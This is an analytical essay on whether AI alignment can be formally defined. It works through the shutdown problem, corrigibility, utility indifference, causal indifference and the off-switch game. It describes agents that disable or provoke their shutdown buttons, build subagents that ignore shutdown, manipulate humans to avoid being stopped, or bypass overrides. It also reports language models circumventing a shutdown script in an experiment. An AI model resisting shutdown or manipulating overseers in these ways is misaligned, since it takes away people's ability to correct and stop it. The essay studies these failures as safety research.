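# Do failed formal definitions show that AI alignment cannot be defined, or only that its definitions are young?

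## What does it mean to meet a safety definition and still fail?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), researchers use many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible, and much current work makes do with "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Since 2010 some researchers have tried to improve on such phrases by stating exact conditions, usually mathematical ones, that a safe system would meet. Someone has then repeatedly described a system that meets the condition but is still unsafe. People disagree about what these failures show, partly because they treat several different kinds of failure as one.

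This pattern also occurs outside computing. In the early 2000s the British government told general practices in England to offer every patient an appointment with a doctor within two working days. Many practices responded by refusing to book anything further ahead, so a patient who wanted to come in on Thursday had to wait until Tuesday to ask. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites a survey in which 30% of patients reported that their practice would not let them book three or more working days in advance. These practices met the target because every appointment they gave fell within the limit, but they made access worse for anyone who needed to plan. *Patient experience of access to primary care* reports that patients also found it harder to see the doctor they preferred.

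The two-day rule is a criterion, meaning a condition that a system either meets or does not, proposed as a stand-in for a property that is harder to define. The intended property is what the government wanted, roughly that people could see a doctor when they needed one. A practice that keeps the rule by closing its diary is a criterion-satisfying failure, because it meets the criterion but lacks the intended property. A counterexample is a case of such a failure, whether described or built. In symbols, let $C(s)$ mean that system $s$ meets the criterion and $P(s)$ that it has the intended property. The designer hopes that $C(s)$ implies $P(s)$ for every system anyone might build, and a single $s$ with $C(s)$ but not $P(s)$ shows that the implication is false. The opposite mismatch, a safe system that fails the criterion, is inconvenient but not dangerous.

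The appointments target also failed in another way. By 2005, practices' own data showed that 99.9% of patients could get an appointment in time. Only 74% of patients reported seeing a doctor within 48 hours, and the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* attributes the gap partly to unreliable data. Some practices may therefore not have followed the rule, and a better rule would not have fixed that.

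### Four failures that pass for one

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a safety proof for an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal: if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. This can go wrong in only a few ways: $\psi$ may be the wrong requirement, $\phi$ may be false, the machine in operation may differ from the agent in the proof, or, less obviously, there may be no agent worth having that satisfies $\psi$.

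A wrong requirement is usually too weak and lets bad systems through. Russell and colleagues use a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. They suggest that the requirement should concern the cleanliness of the floor instead, but a robot could meet that requirement by locking the family out of the room. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models a higher-stakes version of the problem, in which agents are trained on a simplified encoding of human values, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can get through.

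Weak criteria are hard to spot in advance because, as Russell and colleagues say, nobody can verify the specification itself. Proving that $\psi$ leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", and if that existed, it would have been the requirement in the first place. So people usually find out that a criterion is weak when somebody thinks of a counterexample, which partly explains why the history of this subject reads as a series of counterexamples.

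A safety criterion can also be so strict that only useless systems meet it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that always seeks its own shutdown as "fairly safe" but not very useful, since it switches itself off instead of working. Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that accepting a loss of usefulness is risky, because if researchers can offer only agents that shut down reliably but aren't useful, developers may build useful agents that don't shut down reliably. Thornley also proves theorems suggesting that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, agents discriminating and patient enough to be useful will often interfere with their own off-switch. The loss of usefulness can also be partial. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some technical remedies for shutdown resistance impose a high "safety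 tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety.

A safety proof can be mathematically sound and still fail in practice because one of its assumptions is false. In one family of proposals, the agent learns what a human wants by watching that human's choices. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, recount a proof that such an agent has an incentive to follow instructions, provided the human gives optimal ones. If the human is less rational, or the agent starts with inaccurate beliefs about what the human wants, it may ignore the instruction. False assumptions can also undermine pessimistic results. Thorstad examines a theorem that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations, and finds that it assumes an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however strange that goal's implications elsewhere. Thorstad considers this implausible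 for current systems, which generalize from familiar cases to similar new ones. More broadly, much of this literature assumes that the agent maximizes a fixed measure of success. If the AI systems now in use are not like that, many of the criteria describe the wrong kind of system, which would be a third explanation for the failed definitions, besides alignment being undefinable or its definitions being young.

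The remaining case is a faulty build, in which the system never met the criterion. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the script in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The request was clear enough by then, and Grok 4 mostly did not comply. Some of the resistance may still have been confusion about the request rather than a faulty build, since a team at Google DeepMind removed it in three leading models by spelling out how to comply.

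Some of these failures are better evidence than others about whether alignment can be defined. A weak criterion is direct evidence, though mainly about that criterion. A faulty build is no evidence at all, because the fault lies in the implementation rather than the definition. Proving that no useful agent can meet certain conditions requires conditions precise enough to reason from, so the proof is in a sense a success of definition, but it casts doubt on whether the things people informally want from an agent are compatible. Most false assumptions are ordinary modelling errors. They matter to the larger question only if nobody can find a true assumption to replace them, for instance because every candidate requires prior knowledge of what humans value.

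### The shutdown problem

Much of the record concerns one deliberately small problem, and following it takes a few terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of those numbers, with each outcome $o$ weighted by its probability given the action:

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a] = \sum_{o} p(o; a)\, U(a, o)$$

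A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation it might observe, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 to it if it keeps running and 0 if its operators press a shutdown button, which it expects them to do with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If the agent can disable the button at a cost of 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. Nothing like a fear of death enters the calculation. Now let shutdown pay 20. Leaving the button alone is worth 13, and provoking the operators into pressing it, again at a cost of 1, is worth 19. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved general versions of both results. They point out that the second is no safer than the first, because an agent that wants its button pressed and cannot reach it might do harm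 on purpose so that somebody else presses it. (Utility indifference, the earliest proposed remedy, adds a compensating payment so that the agent has no reason to prefer either outcome.)

The larger aim in that paper is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept and assist correction or shutdown by its overseers. Soares and colleagues list four informal requirements:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
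- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The last item is included because an agent can build or direct other systems, called subagents, which may not be bound by its restrictions. Shutting down the agent does little for its overseers if its copies keep running.

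Soares and colleagues formalize the problem in three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers want the button because the utility function they supplied is a first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. The task is to turn it into a new utility function that gives the agent reason to shut down when the button is pressed, no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. The new function should also give the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue the original goals. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

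Later writers mostly use a shorter statement of the problem. In Thornley's version, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three conditions. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. This disagreement is about the intended property and arises before any mathematics. Soares and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they could not say how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour when it is also supposed to get on with its work. Some counterexamples therefore show that a criterion fails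 and also force people to decide what they wanted from it.

### Two readings of the record

On the resistance reading, the record of failures that satisfied a formal criterion is evidence that nobody can usefully formalize alignment, while on the immaturity reading, these failures are normal early progress, in which counterexamples improve definitions. The choice between the readings depends a lot on what "usefully" means, because a criterion can have known failures and still be worth having. After giving many examples of gaming, Bevan and Hood write that nobody would want to return to the health service as it was before targets, when more than a fifth of emergency patients spent over four hours in the department. By the spring of 2004, 5.3% did. An AI criterion probably has to meet a higher standard, since a capable agent may search for loopholes far more thoroughly than a practice manager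 does, and some of its failures might be irreversible.

The resistance reading comes in three strengths, which need different evidence. The strongest is that no adequate definition exists. Großmann (2026) comes close to this in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment presupposes a stable, identifiable set of human intentions or values, whereas these conflict, vary between groups and change over time, partly because of AI itself. Yet Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and obeying a shutdown command might be narrow enough. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) calls the failures of fixed value specifications structural, meaning that better data or algorithms cannot fix them, but limits the claim to specifications that have stopped updating in response to the process they govern.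 Neither argument rests mainly on the list of broken criteria, nor could it, because past failures don't show that the next definition will fail unless someone identifies what the failed ones had in common.

A more modest claim is that every adequate definition is value-laden, meaning that only someone who already knows what humans value can apply it. Carey and Everitt's definition of a controllable agent has this problem. It requires, among other things, that the human ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would do more harm than stopping it. Checking this requires the human's true utility function, and anyone who had that function could simply build an agent to maximize it and would have much less use for a shutdown button. Despite this circularity, Carey and Everitt suggest that a value-laden definition can still serve as a target against which researchers can judge methods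 that rely on partial knowledge. If this version of the resistance reading is right, repairs to definitions will keep failing where the definitions depend on human values.

In the weakest version, an adequate definition may exist, but nobody will find it in time. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the 2015 corrigibility paper's four authors worked, as calling in 2026 for a halt to AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem. The demand makes little sense unless a solution is possible and might otherwise come too late. This view is compatible with the immaturity reading, because a young science can be healthy and still miss a deadline. Whether it is right depends on how fast work on definitions progresses compared with AI development.

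The view that the definitions are only young needs its own support, because "more work is needed" can be said after any number of failures. People could have said it for two thousand years about squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. Defenders of the view have to claim that later definitions exclude the earlier counterexamples without giving up what the earlier definitions secured, and that the failures teach something general enough to guide the next attempt. They also need some reason to expect the process to converge on a definition that survives determined attack, as they believe happened with definitions of security in cryptography. Soares and colleagues made the claim about learning explicit in 2015, when they wrote that their attempts "fail in enlightening ways". Thornley makes a similar claim for impossibility theorems. To be sure that an agent will leave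 its shutdown button alone, designers must make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the conditions also serve as a list of places to look for a solution. In a first pass through the list, Thornley asked whether a useful agent could feasibly violate each condition and whether doing so would help, and found none that earned a clear yes to both.

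## What did utility indifference guarantee, and where did it fail?

Utility indifference is an attractive remedy for the shutdown problem because a designer can apply it without knowing what humans value. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first sign of defection. A capable AI could defeat this arrangement by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to its own destruction. Designers could try to make it indifferent by giving destruction the same utility as successful defection. However, they would first have to know what utility the AI assigns to defection, and anyone who knew that would make defection worthless instead.

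Armstrong's way round this was to connect the explosives to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets them off if the result is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Take all the possible worlds that share a history up to the measurement. Let $u$ be the AI's original utility function, $U(E_1)$ its average over the worlds where the result is 1, and $U(E_0)$ its average over the worlds where the result is 0. The new utility function $v$ is the same as $u$ except in the worlds where the result is 1, and there

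$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

The adjustment replaces the utility the AI would expect from an explosion with the utility it would expect from a dud. Armstrong proved that an AI maximizing $v$ makes the same decisions before the measurement regardless of how likely each result is. The method requires someone to be able to evaluate and change $u$, but not to understand it.

### From a detonator to a button

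Soares, Armstrong and their colleagues replaced the chance event with the shutdown button. Their agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ for its ordinary work and a shutdown utility function $U_S$ that rewards stopping. The obvious way to combine them is to use $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ plus a fixed bonus if somebody does. For an agent whose work is worth 10 and whose shutdown is worth 0, a bonus of 10 removes the incentive to interfere. But if luck then raises the value of its work to 50, and the chance of a press is 0.3, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38, while disabling it, which reduces utility by 1, is worth 50 − 1 = 49.

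A fixed compensating reward also has to be exactly the right size. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a car factory whose agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a stop button, and loses 2 for each one after that. It earns 1 for each electric car, both before and after the press. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars made after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

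Soares and colleagues therefore made the payment depend on the agent's prospects. For a first action $a_1$, an observation $o$ and a final action $a_2$, the combined utility is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]}_{v_N(a_1)} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]}_{v_S(a_1)}$$

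The correction term $f$ is what the agent would expect from its normal work if nobody presses the button, minus what it would expect from shutdown if somebody does. Here is the agent from before, with work worth 10, shutdown worth 0, and any interference with the button costing it 1 in normal utility:

| First action | Chance of a press | $v_N$ | Correction $f$ | Utility after a press | Expected utility |
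|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9 |

The chance of a press varies from 1% to 95% and makes no difference to the last column. If $p$ is the probability of a press after action $a_1$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = (1-p)\,v_N + p\,(v_S + v_N - v_S) = v_N(a_1)$$

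So the agent will not sacrifice anything it values, however small, to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down properly after a press, because the correction term is by then a constant, and adding a constant to every option does not change which one is best. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

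A reader had noticed this equivalence in 2010, in the forum discussion of Armstrong's *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. The reader suggested getting the same behaviour by editing the AI's beliefs so that it ruled out an explosion. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same but preferred to edit the utility function, since an AI with edited beliefs might later see something happen that it believed was impossible.

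### What follows from ignoring the button

The shutdown value $v_S$ cancels out of the equation above along with $p$, so the agent chooses its first action without considering how well or badly a shutdown would go. Most of the known failures come from one of these two cancellations.

In the simplest case, the agent accepts a bad bet. Suppose a bet wins 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. With a 0.3 chance of a press, the bet loses 299.3 on average. The agent accepts it anyway, because the bet raises $v_N$ from 10 to 11 and the correction term makes up for the loss if the button is pressed. That correction exists only in the agent's utility function, so whoever owns the stake still loses it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and list it as something a designer might want,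 separately from making an agent's rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. Treating these as separate goals seems right, but the designer of a shutdown button wants to remove the agent's reason to influence the press and gets effective disbelief along with it.

A more serious failure is that utility indifference gives an agent no incentive to build subagents that obey the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent on a construction site that writes the control software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines halt safely after a press lowers normal utility by 0.01, and that machines that keep running after a press score −1,000,000 on the shutdown utility. Then $v_N$ is 9.99 with obedient machines and 10 with disobedient ones. If the button is pressed and the disobedient machines keep running, the correction term is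 10 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,010, which brings the total back to 10. The agent therefore chooses the disobedient machines. Increasing the penalty does not help, because the correction term grows by the same amount.

For the same reason, the agent has no reason to use resources to repair a part of the shutdown mechanism that has no use in normal work. In 2010, Armstrong had a related worry about AIs that redesign themselves. He thought such an AI would probably keep its indifference, but not automatically. It might, for example, raise the utility of defection in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

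A neater formula would not fix this. A true $U_N$-maximizer would choose the cheaper software, so an agent that must act exactly like one before any press cannot also spend something on obedient machines. Two of the five requirements in the 2015 paper therefore conflict if read strictly. Soares and colleagues report that a different version, from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), avoids the neglect of subagents, though that agent still acts on what amount to false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

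Utility indifference also fails when the agent can make a button press depend on a chance outcome. Suppose the agent will get a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, $v_N$ is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. If it expected people to shut it down after what it counted as good news, it would also have a reason to change their behavior.

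A reader had put a similar case to Armstrong in 2010: someone indifferent to dying could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. Armstrong replied that the draw comes before the measurement. Worlds with the same history up to the measurement all contain the same losing ticket, so the adjustment compensates the AI only for the prospects it has with that ticket. The reader accepted this. The objection failed against a quantum measurement, which nobody can influence. Five years later, a version of it succeeded against a button, which the agent can arrange to press whenever it likes. In the terms of the previous section, the theorem was sound, but its users applied it where one of its assumptions was false.

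### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues guessed that the trouble with the coin came from conditional reasoning. The agent asks what it should expect *given that* nobody presses the button, and an absence of presses can be evidence of good luck. A causal question would be what happens if something outside the agent's control holds the button up. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, shows how to build this into a utility function with a three-sided die whose result $X$ the agent never sees. With a tiny probability the die shows $a$, and a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same tiny probability it shows $b$, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is

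$$U = q\,[X{=}a]\,U_N + (1-q)\,[X{=}b]\,U_S$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and $q$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Only worlds in which the mechanism acted count for anything, and in those worlds pushing or guarding the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to do either. But it cannot tell those worlds from ordinary ones. When it sees the button go down it has to act as though the mechanism was responsible, and shut down.

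Armstrong and O'Rourke give a more everyday example, a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves at the bar. It earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everybody. Staff check the identity of one guest in a hundred at random, and this check plays the same role as Taylor's die. If the robot's reward for drinks counts only for checked guests, and depends on what their documents show, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

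Causal indifference fixes the heavy machinery failure because it gives weight to worlds in which the button goes down. If $q$ is the weight on worlds in which the button stays up, the agent will sacrifice an amount $x$ of normal utility to gain $y$ of shutdown utility whenever $(1-q)\,y > q\,x$. With $q$ at one half, it gives up 0.01 of normal utility for obedient machines to avoid losing a million in shutdown utility. With $q$ very close to 1, it behaves much as it would under the original utility indifference. Causal indifference also stops the coin trick, since the little arm cannot move a button that the hidden mechanism controls.

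Carey and Everitt formally state how causal indifference improves on utility indifference. Utility indifference produces an agent that follows shutdown requests only if the agent can still obey after any first action that is best for its normal work. For causal indifference, it is enough that some obedient policy exists at the start.

These repairs make the agent give up some of its work to stay ready for shutdown. Before the moment when somebody might press the button, Taylor's agent works for a weighted average of its two goals, so it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows which goal to pursue. How much work it gives up depends on $q$ and on the scale of $U_S$. Soares and colleagues had left that amount open, and under causal indifference someone still has to set it through those two parameters.

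Taylor's title refers to two remaining problems, one of which is that the agent makes a new kind of bad bet. In the worlds that count, a die roll determines whether the button goes down, so the agent treats the button's position as unrelated to what people want. If there is a 0.3 chance that people will try to press the button and $q$ is one half, the agent gives a weight of 0.15 to the case in which they try and the button stays up. This almost never happens in reality, so anyone with ordinary beliefs could win money by betting against the agent.

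The other, worse problem is that the agent has a reason to make sure in advance that people will not resist, perhaps by manipulating them. In some of the worlds where the mechanism holds the button up, people press it, see that nothing happens and try something else, such as bombs, which interferes with the agent's normal work. An early form of this problem also came up in the 2010 discussion, where a reader remarked that an AI that ignored the explosives would still avoid alarming the guard, because the guard might have other ways to stop it. Taylor traced both problems to the agent disregarding outcomes that hold nearly all the real probability, and was unsure whether any form of indifference could avoid that.

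### An obedient agent and a manipulated human

So far the agent has misbehaved because of a fault in its calculation about the button. In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, that calculation is correct and the agent obeys every instruction, but the human would still have been better off without the agent.

A human wants the agent to shut down with probability one half, and otherwise wants it to continue. The agent first chooses whether to manipulate the human, and later whether to shut down. Without manipulation, the human asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. With manipulation, a human who wants shutdown fails to ask for it half the time. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, repeats the example with a formula for the human's utility that gives −3/2 for the manipulative policy, where the text states −1/4, so the formula is probably a misprint. Payoffs of 1 when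 a wanted agent keeps running, −3 when an unwanted one does, and 0 for shutdown do give the stated figure:

| What the human wants | Probability | What the human asks for | What the agent does | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent to continue | 1/2 | Continue | Continues | 1 |
| Shutdown; the manipulation fails | 1/4 | Shut down | Shuts down | 0 |
| Shutdown; the manipulation works | 1/4 | Continue | Continues | −3 |

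The expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−3) = −1/4. An agent that shut down at once would give the human 0, and one that obeyed without manipulating would give 1/2.

Both forms of indifference select the manipulative policy. The agent's normal reward is 1 for running plus an arbitrarily small bonus $\gamma$ for manipulating the human. Utility indifference has the agent assume that the human will say "continue", and on that assumption manipulation earns $1 + \gamma$ and honesty earns 1. Causal indifference adds a case in which the human requests shutdown whatever the agent does. Manipulation and honesty earn the same in that case, so the bonus still makes manipulation the better policy overall. Indifference removes a motive for influencing the human's decision, but here the agent manipulates for the bonus and changes the human's request as a side effect.

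Although Example 25 rewards the agent directly for manipulation, developers could plausibly make this mistake, and the shutdown button is there because $U_N$ may contain mistakes. Carey and Everitt's running example elsewhere in the paper is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. Flattery might lengthen those conversations and also weaken a user's resolve to end them, even if the reward never mentions manipulation. Carey and Everitt prove that each form of indifference can lead to proper human control, but their proof assumes that the policies it selects leave the human able and willing to ask for shutdown whenever it is needed, and that assumption is false in Example 25.

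### Has anyone solved the narrow problem?

Two later claims are more optimistic. Holtman describes a safety layer that designers could add to any utility-maximizing agent, and argues that an agent with this layer meets all five requirements from 2015 and a sixth that Holtman adds. The layer builds on Armstrong's 2015 work, in which the agent itself calculates the balancing amount of utility when somebody presses the button. Holtman's agents also have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proof covers a large class of "non-hostile universes", and Holtman grants that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

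Carey and Everitt, writing three years later, class Holtman's method with utility indifference and state that no existing algorithm satisfies all the criteria of Soares and colleagues. Their claim and Holtman's can both be true, because the 2015 paper contains two lists. Holtman's proof concerns the formal requirements for a shutdown button, while Carey and Everitt mean the informal description of corrigibility, under which an agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers at all. Holtman also reports that the formal requirements are not sufficient, since a later paper describes an agent that provably meets all of them and is still less corrigible than one would like.

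The other claim comes from a recent forum discussion, in which one contributor argued that utility indifference with a known adjustment fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two utility functions at any moment. In the contributor's example, a man walking to Tower Bridge in London earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and he receives a payment that keeps his expected earnings the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral at that moment, he gets £10. Because the payment depends on where he is when the button is pressed, he cannot profit from bad luck. In the coin example, a press after tails would pay only what the agent could still expect, which is nothing, so the agent would gain nothing by building the arm.

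This excludes the coin counterexample and keeps the guarantee that the agent will give up nothing to influence whether the button is pressed. That is progress by the immaturity reading's own test, but it solves a smaller problem than the one Soares and colleagues posed. The contributor points out that the man will not spend even a second on a route that passes near both places in case the button is pressed. An agent built on this pattern would not put any resources into obedient machinery either, so this version drops the requirement about subagents.

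Even the narrow claim depends on how the compensation is calculated. The calculation needs an estimate of the utility the agent would have received if the button had not been pressed, and people who want to stop an agent may keep trying when their first attempt fails. If the estimate accounts for these further attempts, the agent has Taylor's reason to prevent them. The agent also needs a safe utility function to switch to. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers had a good $U_S$, but called this assumption unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machinery at once might injure someone, while dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

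Solving an easier problem first is an ordinary way to make progress. It would become a retreat only if people then treated an agent with no motive to touch its button as one under human control, and Example 25 is the main reason not to do so. Changes to the formula fixed both the coin trick and the disobedient machinery, though the fix for the machinery kept the agent from doing some of its normal work. Adjusting the payment or the die doesn't help when the human has been manipulated, because neither formula has a term for whether the human is in a position to decide. Armstrong's method was attractive because it left such things out. On this evidence, the modest form of the resistance reading looks stronger than the extreme one, because researchers have made progress on the parts of the problem they can state without reference to what humans want, and much less on the rest.

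## What did the off-switch game prove, and under which assumptions?

Utility indifference tries to stop an agent from caring whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead tried to give the agent a reason to keep the button working. Their robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. The human's decision to switch it off therefore gives it information about its goal.

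Researchers call this kind of set-up an assistance game. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, list three principles behind it: the robot aims only to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In the best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot works out the human's goals from what the human does. As a safety criterion, the three principles stand in for people's ability to stop the robot when it is about to do harm.

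### The game and its proof

The robot is considering an action, such as booking an expensive hotel for a human. The action is worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

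Suppose the robot thinks the booking is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the booking is worth 10 | If it is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The general proof is short. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, that is no worse than acting and no worse than switching off, so the same holds on average:

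$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

If the robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative, deferring is strictly better. Its advantage over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\}$$

which in the example is the smaller of 6 and 4. The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident but does not disappear. At 99% confidence that the booking is good, deferring is worth 9.9 and acting 9.8.

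The proof depends on the human's choice tracking $U$. If a random event such as lightning shut the robot down 30% of the time regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 2 the robot would expect from acting at once.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the booking is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e$$

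This falls below 2, the value of acting, once $e$ exceeds 0.4. If $p$ is the robot's probability that the booking is good, deferring is worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$, so for $p$ above one half the robot defers only while $e \le 1-p$. Since $1-p$ is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, it defers as long as it considers the human no more likely to be wrong than it is. (The rule is this tidy only because the stakes are equal on both sides.)

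Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, whose errors become rarer as more is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to allow better actions, and this gain increases with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

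*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game in which chance determines what kind of human the robot faces. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in that model minimizes their own utility, which is an odd way to model a person who makes mistakes. In the hotel example, this human corresponds to $e = 1$, where deferring is worth −4.

A robot that is certain the booking is worth 10 gets $10(1-e)$ by deferring, so it stops deferring if there is any chance of human error. Benavoli and colleagues obtained the same result with a robot that learns. It estimates a human's tastes from a list of the human's comparisons, for instance between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and then decides whether to defer. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 slightly unreliable comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate, as an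 ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also tracked how uncertain their estimates were sometimes did. With a fallible human, uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it.

### Robots that have learned enough

The off-switch game lasts one round, whereas an assistant that works for the same person for years will become less uncertain about what that person wants. Suppose the human errs with probability 0.2. At the start, deferring is worth 4 and acting is worth 2, so the robot asks whether to book the hotel, and the human says yes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the booking is good rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. A minute later the human changes their mind and tells the robot to stop. If the robot treats this as a fresh answer, as likely to be wrong as the first, the two answers cancel out and the probability returns to 0.6. Acting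 is again worth 2 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot books the hotel despite being told to stop.

After the first answer, the robot could have worked out that no single further answer would change its decision. Acting was worth about 7.1 and deferring again about 6.6, so the robot had reason to disconnect the switch before the human could reconsider. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a robot that has taken account of what it can learn from the human has no further reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents resist human overrides, but it similarly limits this argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see intervention as interference with no corrective value.

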